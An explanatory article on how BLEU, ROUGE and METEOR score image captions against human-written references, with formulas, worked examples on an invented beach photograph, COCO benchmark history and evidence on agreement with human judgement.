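# BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr in image captioning: what they measure and how far they agree with human judgement

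## Scoring a caption against captions people wrote

In image captioning, a computer describes a picture in ordinary language, usually in one sentence. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr are formulas that score this sentence by comparing it with captions people wrote for the same picture. The more words and phrases they share, the higher the score. None of the formulas uses the picture itself. BLEU and METEOR come from research on machine translation, and ROUGE from research on text summarisation. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2015) designed CIDEr specifically for captions.

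What a caption should contain depends on its purpose. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes captions that replace an image, such as for a reader who cannot see it, from captions that accompany one, as in a newspaper. Most captioning research aims at the first kind. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier argued in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (2013) that such captions should be concrete, saying what the picture shows, and generic, calling a person "a woman" or "a skateboarder" instead of giving a name.

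Captions that plainly describe an image are scarce on the web, because people usually write for readers who can already see the picture and leave out the obvious. Hodosh and colleagues report that, in a sample of 100 images from a large collection of Flickr photographs, 67 captions gave information that nobody could have got from the image. Researchers therefore pay people to write plain descriptions and score other captions against them.

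### Why researchers wanted a formula

Vedantam and colleagues call studies in which people rate captions "expensive, hard to reproduce, and slow to evaluate". Papineni, Roukos and colleagues made a similar complaint about machine translation in 2002, in *BLEU*. Human evaluation of translations can take weeks or months and uses labour that nobody can reuse, while developers change their systems daily and need to know which changes helped. They proposed scoring a machine translation higher the closer it is to a professional human one. This requires a collection of good human translations and a numerical measure of closeness, but once the collection exists, scoring another system takes almost no further work.

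Early captioning research also had trouble comparing systems. Hodosh and colleagues found that groups working on the same 1,000 images reported different measures or tested on different parts of the data. Human ratings from separate studies did not solve this problem, because one system might attempt much more specific descriptions than another, which is harder.

Early captioning research borrowed scores from translation and summarisation because the tasks seemed similar. In *Baby Talk* (2011), Kulkarni, Premraj and colleagues presented a system that detected objects in an image and built sentences around them. They observed that one could view the task as "machine translation from images to text", which made BLEU seem a reasonable choice. In the same year, Yang, Teo and colleagues, in *Corpus-Guided Sentence Generation of Natural Images*, treated a caption as a summary of the image and used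 a version of ROUGE that counts single words. Machine translation later influenced captioning models too, and was the main inspiration for the neural network in *Show and Tell* (2016), which takes an image in place of the source sentence.

Both 2011 teams had doubts about the scores they borrowed. Kulkarni and colleagues warned that descriptions of an image vary more than translations of a sentence. For one photograph, their system correctly named a chair, green grass and a potted plant, but the human description mentioned none of them, so BLEU would penalize all three. They still reported BLEU because it was the standard method. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that a finite set of human captions cannot cover every sentence a person might write, and also asked people to rate relevance and readability. Hodosh and colleagues concluded that researchers should not automate the evaluation of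 newly generated captions at all. They preferred to test whether a system could pick suitable captions from a fixed pool, which is much easier to score.

In *Comparing Automatic Evaluation Measures for Image Description* (2014), Elliott and Keller tested how well the borrowed scores track human judgement and offered an explanation of why the analogy with translation and summarisation is loose. A translator or summariser works from a source text, which they describe as a "lexical and semantic framework" that limits what the output can say and suggests many of the words. Someone describing an image has to decide both what to mention and how to word it.

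Elliott and Keller present this as a hypothesis, but their examples fit it well. Five people described one snowy photograph of a woman with an animal. Three called the animal a cat, one called it a small dog, and one wrote only "an animal". One mentioned the woman's brown vest and another her red scarf. In another example, a system's caption read "A man is attempting a stunt with a bicycle", while the human caption described a BMX biker jumping off a ramp. Expert judges gave the system's caption full marks for accuracy, although the two captions share almost no words. Low overlap can therefore mean that a caption is wrong, or only that its writer made different choices.

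### The basic terms, on one example

Take an invented photograph of a dog running on a beach. Two people have described it:

- "a brown dog runs across the wet sand"
- "a dog is running on the beach"

Two captioning systems then produce one sentence each:

- the wrong caption: "a brown dog runs across the street"
- the right caption: "a wet puppy sprints along the shore"

The captions that people wrote are the *references*, and a caption being scored is a *candidate*. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, so "brown dog" is a 2-gram and "runs across the" is a 3-gram. Each candidate here has seven words, so it contains seven 1-grams, six 2-grams, five 3-grams and four 4-grams.

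*Precision* is the share of the candidate's words or n-grams that also occur in the references. Six of the seven words in the wrong caption occur in the first reference, all but "street", so its precision is 6/7, or 0.86. *Recall* is the share of a reference's words that the candidate contains. The first reference has eight words and the wrong caption lacks "wet" and "sand", so its recall is 6/8, or 0.75. Both ideas come from information retrieval, as Papineni (2002) acknowledged in *Machine Translation Evaluation* when he applied them to translation. Either measure can mislead when used alone, since the two-word caption "a dog" has perfect precision here and a very long caption could reach high recall by mentioning everything.

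The *F-measure* combines precision P and recall R into one number:

$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

When the constant β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, the wrong caption, which puts the dog in a street, has an F-measure of 0.80 against the first reference. The right caption shares only "a", "wet" and "the" with that reference, so its precision is 3/7, its recall is 3/8 and its F-measure is 0.40, half the wrong caption's score. The match on "wet" is partly luck, since the word describes the puppy in one sentence and the sand in the other.

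To find out how often a score goes wrong in this way, researchers collect human ratings and compute a *rank correlation*, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. *Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank four captions A, B, C, D and a score puts them in the order A, C, B, D. Five of the six pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. *Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of raw values, and for the same two lists it is 0.80. A rho from one study and a tau from another are therefore not directly comparable. Human ratings on a short scale also produce many ties, which variants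 of tau (tau-b and tau-c) handle differently.

The beach photograph has only one pair of candidate captions. Anyone who saw the picture would prefer the right caption, but the F-measure gives the wrong one the higher score, so tau is −1. Real tests use thousands of captions. As a rough guide, Elliott and Keller follow a statistics textbook that counts a coefficient of 0.11 to 0.4 as weak, 0.41 to 0.7 as moderate and 0.71 to 0.9 as strong. Researchers can compare scores with human judgements caption by caption, or they can average each captioning system's scores and check whether the averages rank the systems as people would.

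### The COCO captions and the 2015 server

The borrowed scores became a fixed set through one collection of images. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) used the photographs in COCO (Common Objects in Context), an existing collection whose makers had searched Flickr for pictures with several objects in natural surroundings. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing service Mechanical Turk wrote just over a million captions. The plan was to have five references for every image, with 82,783 images for training systems, 40,504 for validation (tuning and checking them) and 40,775 for the final test.

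The workers' instructions removed some of the freedom Elliott and Keller describe. They had to cover all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, skip unimportant details, and avoid starting with "There is". They could not give people proper names or guess at what happened before or after. These rules affect every score computed on COCO. A candidate that names a famous person or mentions a small object in the background will have few matches among the references, even if it is accurate.

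Chen and colleagues collected 40 references for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test images, because Vedantam and colleagues had found that most scores agree better with human judgement when there are more references. The exception was BLEU computed on single words. A simple model in *Microsoft COCO Captions* helps to explain why more references help. Suppose each writer independently uses a certain word with probability p when the thing it names is in the picture. Then the probability that all k references omit the word is (1 − p)^k. If one writer in five would use the word, five references all miss it about 33% of the time, while forty all miss it about once in 7,500 images. The probability p varies a good deal from word to word. People nearly always write "elephant" when there is an elephant, but they use "bright" inconsistently.

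Chen and colleagues also set up an evaluation server, because groups often got different results from their own implementations of the same score. Researchers uploaded their captions, and the server split them all into words in the same way, removed punctuation and computed the scores. It kept the test references private and limited the number of submissions, to reduce the risk of researchers tuning their systems to the test. It returned four versions of BLEU, with n-grams of up to one, two, three and four words, along with METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr-D. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words two sentences share, and CIDEr-D adds safeguards against captions that score well but read badly.

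To see how a person would do, Chen and colleagues collected one more human caption for each test image and scored it as if a system had written it:

| Score | Against 5 references | Against 40 references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.663 | 0.880 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.469 | 0.744 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.321 | 0.603 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.217 | 0.471 |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.335 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.854 | 0.910 |

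A competent human caption gets a BLEU-4 of only 0.217 against five references, because people word the same content in many ways. Against forty references the score more than doubles, though the writing is no better. Papineni and colleagues found the same effect in translation, where one human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, and they warned against even rough comparisons between tests with different numbers of references. CIDEr-D rises much less, probably because it averages over all the references, while the other metrics use the best match. The rows are also on different scales, so 0.854 for CIDEr-D does not mean it is more lenient than BLEU-4.

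Chen and colleagues hoped to supplement the server's scores with human evaluations every year. They called human experiments essential for telling whether new systems were improving or merely fitting a particular score.

### How widely researchers adopted the set

Berger and colleagues found 71 different automatic scores in 314 papers on English image captioning, drawn from 15 conferences and journals in language processing, computer vision and machine learning. From 2015 on, five scores appeared far more often than the rest: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that two captions mention, so it depends less on exact phrasing. The average paper used about four and a half scores by 2019, and the number has stayed between four and five since. Over the same period, the share of papers that included human judgements of captions fell.

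These metrics are starting to lose their dominance. Berger and colleagues report growing use of alternatives in recent years, many of which compare the candidate caption with the image itself. Their trend figures stop at 2023 because they collected the papers before the end of 2024. They counted only scores reported in the main text of papers with "caption" or "description" in the title.

Work from 2026 suggests that the five older scores are still in everyday use, though nobody has counted how often. *Rigel* (2026), which introduces a rival score, describes them as still standard in the literature despite their often weak correlation with human judgement. *Sentinel2Cap* (2026), which presents a new collection of captioned satellite images, evaluates its captions with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) attributes the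 wide adoption of such scores to their speed and objectivity. The captions have changed more than the scoring, because many now come from multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and tend to write longer and more detailed descriptions. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) caution that the conventional scores may no longer be reliable for such captions.

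## BLEU: how much of the caption appears in the references

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", to compare whole translation systems. They gave each system a single score for its output on a test set of about 500 sentences. Because a sentence can have several good translations, they compared the output with more than one reference. BLEU starts from n-gram precision, and the rest of the formula is meant to stop bad output from scoring well.

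### Clipping

The candidate "the the the" would have a precision of 3/3 for the beach photograph, because all three words occur in the references. Papineni and colleagues prevented this by *clipping* the counts, so that an n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often. Each beach reference contains "the" once, so the limit is one and the clipped precision is 1/3. If one reference had been "the brown dog runs across the sand", the limit would be two and the precision 2/3.

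For a set of images, Chen and colleagues write the clipped precision for n-grams of length n as

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k \min\left(h_k(c_i),\ \max_j h_k(s_{ij})\right)}{\sum_i \sum_k h_k(c_i)}$$

Here c_i is the candidate for image i, s_ij is the j-th reference for that image, and h_k is the number of times the n-gram k occurs in a caption. The two beach captions have these precisions:

| n-gram length | "a brown dog runs across the street" | "a wet puppy sprints along the shore" |
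|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/7 | 3/7 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 0/4 |

In the wrong caption, only the n-gram ending in "street" fails to match at each length. The right caption shares three single words with the references, but the words next to them differ, so none of its longer n-grams match.

### Combining the four lengths

Papineni and colleagues took single-word matches as a sign that a translation has the right content, and longer matches as a sign that it reads fluently. They combined the precisions for lengths one to four with a geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single words.

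Chen and colleagues scored human captions against five references. If the length penalty described below had no effect, their BLEU scores imply that about 66% of the words matched, 33% of the 2-grams, 15% of the 3-grams and 7% of the 4-grams, so each extra word roughly halves the share. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four precisions, so halving any one of them lowers the score by the same 16%. Papineni and colleagues stopped at four words because that agreed best with their human judges, although three and five did about as well.

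For the wrong caption, the geometric mean is

$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.81$$

### The brevity penalty

Precision alone rewards very short captions. Recall would usually correct this, but it is hard to define over several references because a good candidate uses only one of their alternative wordings. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of the references "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" contains every word of all three, but it is a worse translation than "I always do".

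They therefore penalized shortness itself. Let c be the total number of words in the candidates. For each candidate, take the length of the reference closest to it in length, and let r be the sum of these lengths. The *brevity penalty* is

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

and the full score, using n-grams of up to N words, is

$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n\right)$$

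The brevity penalty reduces a score to 89% of its value when the output is 10% too short, and to 37% when the output is half the proper length. For the two-word caption "a dog", the beach reference closer in length has seven words, so the penalty cuts the caption's BLEU-1 from 1 to 0.08. Captions that are too long need no separate penalty, because extra words already lower precision.

Both beach captions have seven words, the same length as the reference "a dog is running on the beach", so neither receives a brevity penalty. The wrong caption gets a BLEU-1 of 0.86 and a BLEU-4 of 0.81, while the right caption gets 0.43 and 0. If the eight-word reference were the only one, the brevity penalty would multiply the scores by 0.87, and the wrong caption's BLEU-4 would drop to 0.70.

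Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, call the brevity penalty a "stop-gap measure" for BLEU's lack of recall. The penalty depends on how many words the candidate has, not which ones. It also weakens as more references are added, because with forty of them, one is nearly always close to the candidate's length.

### Why BLEU works better on a corpus than on a caption

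A third caption for the beach photograph, "a brown dog is running across the beach", is accurate, and every word in it comes from one of the references, so its BLEU-1 is 1. Six of its seven 2-grams match, and so do two of its six 3-grams. But the caption switches between the wordings of the two references, and none of its five 4-grams occurs in either. One zero makes the product zero, so its BLEU-4 is 0, the same as for a caption about a different picture.

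Individual captions often get a BLEU-4 of 0, even when a person wrote them for the image. A ten-word caption has seven 4-grams. If about 7% of them match the references, as the human COCO scores imply, the average caption has about half a match, so at least half of the captions must have none and would score 0. Chen and colleagues say BLEU does poorly on individual sentences because long matches are rare.

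BLEU avoids most of this trouble on a large test set because it adds up the matches for all images before dividing. Suppose a system captions two images, and one caption has the match counts of the wrong caption while the other has those of the right caption. The pooled precisions are 9/14, 5/12, 4/10 and 3/8, which give a BLEU-4 of 0.45. Averaging the two separate scores, 0.81 and 0, would give 0.40. With pooling, a caption without any 4-gram match lowers the overall score but doesn't reduce it to zero. The brevity penalty also uses total lengths, so a long caption for one image can make up for a short one for another.

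Papineni and colleagues relied on this pooling, expecting BLEU to misjudge many individual sentences but the errors to average out over the test set. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that BLEU was meant for large documents with several references, yet translation researchers very often apply it to single sentences with one reference. Captioning datasets usually provide several references, but a study that compares scores with human ratings for each caption still has to compute BLEU on about ten words at a time.

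The standard repair is *smoothing*, which replaces zero counts with something small. The difficulty is choosing what to put there. One option is to count a missing match as 0.1 of a match. Another is to add 1 to both the matches and the total for every length above one word. The choice can change which caption wins:

| Caption | No smoothing | Zero becomes 0.1 | Add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a brown dog is running across the beach" | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
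| "two young men are running on the beach" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The caption about two young men is wrong, but it contains the 4-gram "running on the beach", so it scores higher than the accurate caption unless the smoothing is generous. The definition of n-gram precision doesn't determine how generous the smoothing should be, so a BLEU score for a single caption means little unless the researchers name the smoothing they used. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares the competing methods for translation.

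The public scoring code for COCO, *Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), returns a BLEU score for each image alongside the pooled score. It adds 10⁻¹⁵ to each match count, which is far too little to work as smoothing, so the accurate caption in the table would get a BLEU-4 of about 0.0001. Anyone who correlates these per-image scores with human ratings will have many captions scored near zero, with hardly any useful distinction among them.

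### How captioning researchers changed BLEU

Early captioning papers used much less of the formula. Elliott and Keller list four papers from 2011 and 2012, including *Baby Talk*, that reported BLEU on single words without a brevity penalty. This score is the clipped share of the candidate's words that occur in some reference. Word order doesn't affect it, so "street the across runs dog brown a" scores 0.86, the same as the wrong caption it scrambles.

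Dropping the penalty also brings back the advantage of short captions. Vedantam and colleagues took 48 human descriptions of a man fishing from a canoe on a lake and scored each against the other 47. The top three on BLEU-1 without the penalty were "A man is fishing on a lake", "A man fishing in a canoe" and "man fishing in a canoe". Each leaves out either the canoe or the lake. A description of a lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake came last, largely because its words were less common.

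In 2014 Elliott and Keller knew of no captioning paper except their own that had used BLEU with longer n-grams. They recommended giving up BLEU-1, which correlated only weakly with human ratings, and listed smoothed BLEU with n-grams of up to four words and the brevity penalty among the better options. Practice was already shifting. *Show and Tell* reported BLEU-1 on older collections, including a rise from 25 to 59 on the Pascal images, where human captions score about 69, but it reported a BLEU-4 of 27.7 on the new COCO images. These scores are multiplied by 100, as is common. Comparing the 59 with the 27.7 doesn't show which images the system described better, because 4-grams match much less often than single words.

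The COCO server then made BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 standard, all with a brevity penalty based on the closest reference length. The names are slightly misleading because BLEU-4 averages precision over sequences of one to four words, not just four. Single-word matches therefore affect all four scores, so gains on all four are not independent evidence of a better system. Machine captions soon outscored human ones on BLEU-4, which was an early reason to doubt it as a measure of caption quality.

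### Which changes to a caption move the score

Small edits to the longer beach reference show what BLEU responds to:

| Caption | Accurate? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "a brown dog runs across the wet sand" | yes | 1.00 |
| "one brown dog runs across the wet sand" | yes | 0.84 |
| "a brown dog runs across the wet street" | no | 0.84 |
| "a brown cat runs across the wet sand" | no | 0.59 |
| "a brown dog sprints across the wet sand" | yes | 0.50 |

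Changing "a" to "one" lowers the score as much as moving the dog from the sand to a street. The harmless change from "runs" to "sprints" lowers it more than turning the dog into a cat. This happens because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to more n-grams than a word at either end, and "sprints" breaks four of the five 4-grams. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that BLEU weights all words equally, so losing a content word lowers the score no more than losing a function word. A synonym counts as a match only if one of the reference writers happened to use it.

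Real translations show the same weakness. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two machine translations of a news sentence about Iran refusing to attend a conference. One is garbled and never mentions the refusal, but it matches 27 words, 20 2-grams, 15 3-grams and 10 4-grams. The other is clear and complete, and matches 24 words, 19 2-grams, 15 3-grams and 12 4-grams. Two judges rated how much of the meaning came through on a five-point scale, giving the garbled version 3 and 2 and the clear version 5 and 4. The clear version gets no credit for paraphrasing "would boycott", the wording in the reference printed in the paper, as "will not attend".

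Word order affects BLEU-4 only within stretches of four words. Callison-Burch and colleagues count the reorderings this allows. If a sentence is cut wherever two neighbouring words do not form a matching 2-gram, the pieces can be rearranged without losing any matches, because no matching n-gram crosses a cut. A sentence of k words with b matching 2-grams has k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders. One 18-word translation with 10 matching 2-grams therefore has 8!, or 40,320, versions that score at least as well, nearly all of them nonsense. The number shrinks quickly as a sentence gets closer to a reference. The wrong beach caption has only two pieces, but swapping them gives "street a brown dog runs across the", which still scores 0.81.

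A system trained on human captions will seldom write such nonsense and is more likely to produce a fluent sentence with the roles reversed. Suppose the only reference is "a small child in a red coat watches a large dog on the grass", and the candidate is "a large dog on the grass watches a small child in a red coat". All the words match, as do 12 of 13 2-grams, 9 of 12 3-grams and 7 of 11 4-grams. BLEU-4 is again 0.81, even though the candidate has the dog watching the child.

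Adding references also makes BLEU somewhat more lenient, because a candidate has more fragments to match. Callison-Burch and colleagues observe that a candidate can match fragments from different references while expressing the same thing twice, for example by using both "carry" and "take" where the original has one verb.

BLEU does not always penalize omissions. Suppose four of five reference captions mention a surfer behind the dog, and the fifth is only "a dog is running on the beach". A candidate identical to the fifth omits the surfer but still gets a perfect BLEU-4 of 1, because all its n-grams occur in a reference and it is the same length as that reference.

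## ROUGE and METEOR: how much of the references the caption covers

BLEU can give a perfect score to a caption that omits the surfer, because it doesn't measure recall, which is how much of the references the caption covers. This would be a serious fault in summarisation. In a typical test from 2004, systems had to condense about ten news articles into 100 words, which left so little room for padding that a summary failed mainly by leaving out something important. Chin-Yew Lin released ROUGE, short for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", that same year. METEOR, which came from machine translation, followed in 2005 and gives recall even more weight than the version of ROUGE used in captioning.

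### Three kinds of ROUGE

The simplest version, ROUGE-N, is the share of the references' n-grams that also occur in the candidate. For a candidate c with references s_j, and with h_k again counting how often the n-gram k occurs in a caption, Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_j \sum_k \min\left(h_k(c),\ h_k(s_j)\right)}{\sum_j \sum_k h_k(s_j)}$$

The two beach references contain 15 words in total. The wrong caption, "a brown dog runs across the street", matches six words of the first and three of the second, so its ROUGE-1 is 9/15, or 0.60. The right caption, "a wet puppy sprints along the shore", matches three words of the first and two of the second, so its ROUGE-1 is 5/15, or 0.33. For 2-grams, the wrong caption scores 5/13 and the right one scores 0.

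If a metric measures only recall, a caption can get a perfect score by repeating everything in the references. For example, the two references strung together, "a brown dog runs across the wet sand a dog is running on the beach", get a perfect ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. A word limit prevents this in summarisation, but captions usually have none, and Vedantam and colleagues note that ROUGE tends to reward long sentences.

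ROUGE-L adds precision and takes word order into account. It uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that occur in both sentences in the same order, with any number of other words in between. To find its length, a program compares the first i words of one sentence with the first j words of the other and fills in a table:

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1)+1 & \text{if word } i \text{ equals word } j \\ \max\left(L(i-1,\,j),\ L(i,\,j-1)\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

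The table starts from zeros, and its last entry is the length for the full sentences. Dividing this length by the number of words in the candidate gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. ROUGE-L is the F-measure of the two.

The wrong caption shares the six-word subsequence "a brown dog runs across the" with the first reference. The right caption shares three words with that reference, but "wet" comes before "the" in one sentence and after it in the other, so the longest common subsequence has only two words. Here the order requirement happens to remove a coincidental match, since "wet" describes the puppy in the caption and the sand in the reference.

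ROUGE-L doesn't penalize gaps, so it doesn't require the long unbroken matches that BLEU-4 does. But it penalizes large rearrangements more than BLEU-4 does. The caption in which a large dog watches a small child, where the reference has the child watching the dog, scored 0.81 on BLEU-4. It scores 0.50 on ROUGE-L, because its longest common subsequence with the reference is "a small child in a red coat", which is seven of 14 words.

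A third version, ROUGE-S, counts *skip-bigrams*, which are pairs of words in their original order, adjacent or not. A four-word sentence has six. The wrong caption has 21 skip-bigrams and shares 15 of them with the first reference, which has 28, while the right caption shares only two. If ROUGE-S uses the same F-measure as ROUGE-L on COCO, the wrong caption scores about 0.60 and the right one about 0.08. Programs usually limit the gap between the two words, because a shared pair such as "a ... the" from opposite ends of two sentences is weak evidence that they agree. Elliott and Keller tested ROUGE-SU4, which allows up to four words in between and also gives some credit for single words.

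### What the COCO code does with several references

Early captioning papers used different versions of ROUGE. Since the COCO server adopted ROUGE-L, an unlabelled "ROUGE" in a captioning paper has usually meant ROUGE-L.

*Microsoft COCO Caption Evaluation* sets the constant β in ROUGE's F-measure to 1.2. Vedantam, who wrote this part of the code, chose the value after a discussion with Hovey, a summarisation researcher who had worked with Lin. ROUGE's full name begins with "recall-oriented", but this β favours recall only mildly. The F-measure is a weighted harmonic mean in which recall has a weight of β²/(1 + β²), which is 59% here, leaving 41% for precision.

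For each candidate, the code computes precision and recall against every reference. It then takes the highest precision and the highest recall and combines them:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+1.2^2)\,P_{\max}\,R_{\max}}{R_{\max}+1.2^2\,P_{\max}}$$

The wrong caption's highest precision (6/7) and highest recall (6/8) are both against the first reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.79. The right caption's highest precision and recall are both 2/7, so it gets 0.29. That score comes entirely from "a" and "the", so an unrelated caption such as "a cat sleeps soundly under the table" would also get 0.29.

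The highest precision and the highest recall can come from different references. Suppose a third person had written only "a dog runs". The wrong caption contains all three words in order, so its highest recall becomes 1, while its highest precision is still the 6/7 from the first reference. Its ROUGE-L rises to 0.94, although its best score against any single reference is 0.79. In their paper on CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues instead describe ROUGE-L as the highest F-measure against any single reference, which would leave the score at 0.79. The two methods give the same result whenever one reference has both maxima. COCO's eight-word minimum should make such extreme cases rare, but they would be more likely in a collection with very short references.

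The code computes ROUGE-L for each caption, then averages the scores over the images. Each caption therefore has a usable score, and every image counts equally. In BLEU, longer captions count more because they contribute more n-grams to the pooled counts.

### METEOR: matching words one to one

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several faults they saw in BLEU. They objected that BLEU does not measure recall, can give single sentences a score of zero, and uses long n-grams, which measure word order only indirectly. They also objected that its n-gram counts can match a function word with an unrelated occurrence of the same word.

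Their evidence for recall came from translation. For seven Chinese-to-English systems, they correlated each metric's scores with the systems' average human ratings. The correlation was 0.817 for BLEU, 0.752 for single-word precision, 0.941 for single-word recall and 0.964 for the full METEOR, though seven systems are too few to separate the top two. The pattern also held for individual sentences, but the correlations were much lower. On translations from Arabic, they were 0.287 for precision, 0.334 for recall and 0.347 for METEOR. Most of METEOR's improvement over precision came from recall.

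METEOR first builds an *alignment*, which pairs words in the candidate with words in one reference. Each word can have at most one partner. The 2005 version works in stages:

1. It pairs identical words.
2. Among the words left over, it pairs those with the same stem, such as "runs" and "running".
3. Among the words still left over, it pairs synonyms according to WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with a shared meaning.

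At each stage the program makes as many pairs as possible. If there are several ways to do this, it picks the one with the fewest crossings. Two pairs cross if their words appear in opposite orders in the candidate and the reference, as "wet" and "the" do in the right caption and the first beach reference.

Precision P is then the share of the candidate's words that have a partner, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that do. Banerjee and Lavie combine them as

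$$F_{mean} = \frac{10\,P\,R}{R+9P}$$

This is the F-measure with β = 3, which gives recall 90% of the weight. To account for word order, they group the matched words into as few *chunks* as possible. A chunk is a run of words that are next to each other, in the same order, in both sentences. The score is

$$\text{METEOR} = F_{mean}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3\right)$$

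If no two matched words are next to each other in both sentences, there are as many chunks as matches and the penalty halves the score. The penalty quickly becomes negligible as the runs get longer, because the ratio of chunks to matches is cubed.

With exact matches only, the wrong caption has six matches in one chunk. Its precision is 6/7 and its recall 6/8 against the first reference, so its F_mean is 0.76, and the penalty removes about 0.2% of that. The right caption has three matches in three chunks, so its F_mean is 0.38, and the penalty halves that to a final score of 0.19. These figures count matches on "a" and "the". The exact matcher in Banerjee and Lavie's experiments skipped common function words, and without them the right caption's only exact match would be the accidental one on "wet".

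Two captions from the discussion of BLEU make the comparison more informative:

| Caption | Accurate? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR (2005, exact matches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a brown dog is running across the beach" | yes | 0 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| "a brown dog runs across the street" | no | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| "two young men are running on the beach" | no | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| "a wet puppy sprints along the shore" | yes | 0 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

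ROUGE-L and METEOR both rank the first caption highest, although BLEU-4 scored it at zero because it mixed the wordings of two references. Both still score the puppy caption well below one about two men who aren't in the picture, because the puppy caption uses different words from the references.

### The version that captioning researchers use

The COCO code runs METEOR 1.5, which Denkowski and Lavie (2014) describe in *Meteor Universal*. This version adds a fourth kind of match, for paraphrases, and considers all four kinds together instead of in stages. It first covers as many words as possible, then minimizes the number of chunks.

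The paraphrases come from collections of translated text. If two English phrases can both translate the same foreign phrase, they are probably close in meaning. For English phrases e₁ and e₂, the estimate sums over every foreign phrase f that could link them:

$$P(e_2 \mid e_1) = \sum_f P(f \mid e_1)\,P(e_2 \mid f)$$

Denkowski and Lavie discard pairs with a total probability below 0.01, as well as candidate pairs in which one side contains only function words.

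Version 1.5 also weights the words. With n^c content words and n^f function words in the candidate, of which a matcher i covers m_i^c and m_i^f, precision becomes

$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i\left(\delta\, m_i^{c} + (1-\delta)\, m_i^{f}\right)}{\delta\, n^{c} + (1-\delta)\, n^{f}}$$

Recall uses the same formula with the reference's words. The rest keeps the earlier structure but replaces its fixed numbers with parameters:

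$$F_{mean} = \frac{P\,R}{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{mean}\left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here β is an exponent and has nothing to do with the β of the F-measure. The 2005 formula fits the same scheme, so the settings are directly comparable:

| Setting | 2005 | Version 1.5, English |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of recall, α | 0.90 | 0.85 |
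| Largest penalty, γ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Exponent of the penalty, β | 3 | 0.20 |
| Weight of content words, δ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Exact match | 1 | 1 |
| Stem match | 1 | 0.6 |
| Synonym match | 1 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase match | none | 0.6 |

Denkowski and Lavie tune these values to agree with people's judgements of translations. The COCO server uses the English defaults, so nobody adjusted METEOR's preference for recall to what people want from a caption. Denkowski's manual for the software, *Meteor 1.5*, also advises against removing punctuation because the tuning included it, but the COCO code removes punctuation before it calls METEOR. This probably has little effect on captions of one short sentence.

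The change in the exponent matters much more. In an example from Denkowski's manual, a translation system's output has about 45,400 matched words in 20,118 chunks, and the penalty removes 51% of the score, leaving 0.32. With the 2005 constants it would have removed about 4%. An exponent of 0.2 makes the penalty so flat that seven matches lose 41% even in a single chunk, and 60% when scattered. This explains much of why human captions on COCO have a METEOR score of only 0.252 against five references. It also puts scores from the 2005 formula and version 1.5 on different scales. With exact matches, and only "a" and "the" counted as function words, switching from the 2005 formula to version 1.5 lowers the wrong beach caption's score from 0.76 to about 0.42 and the right one's from 0.19 to about 0.10.

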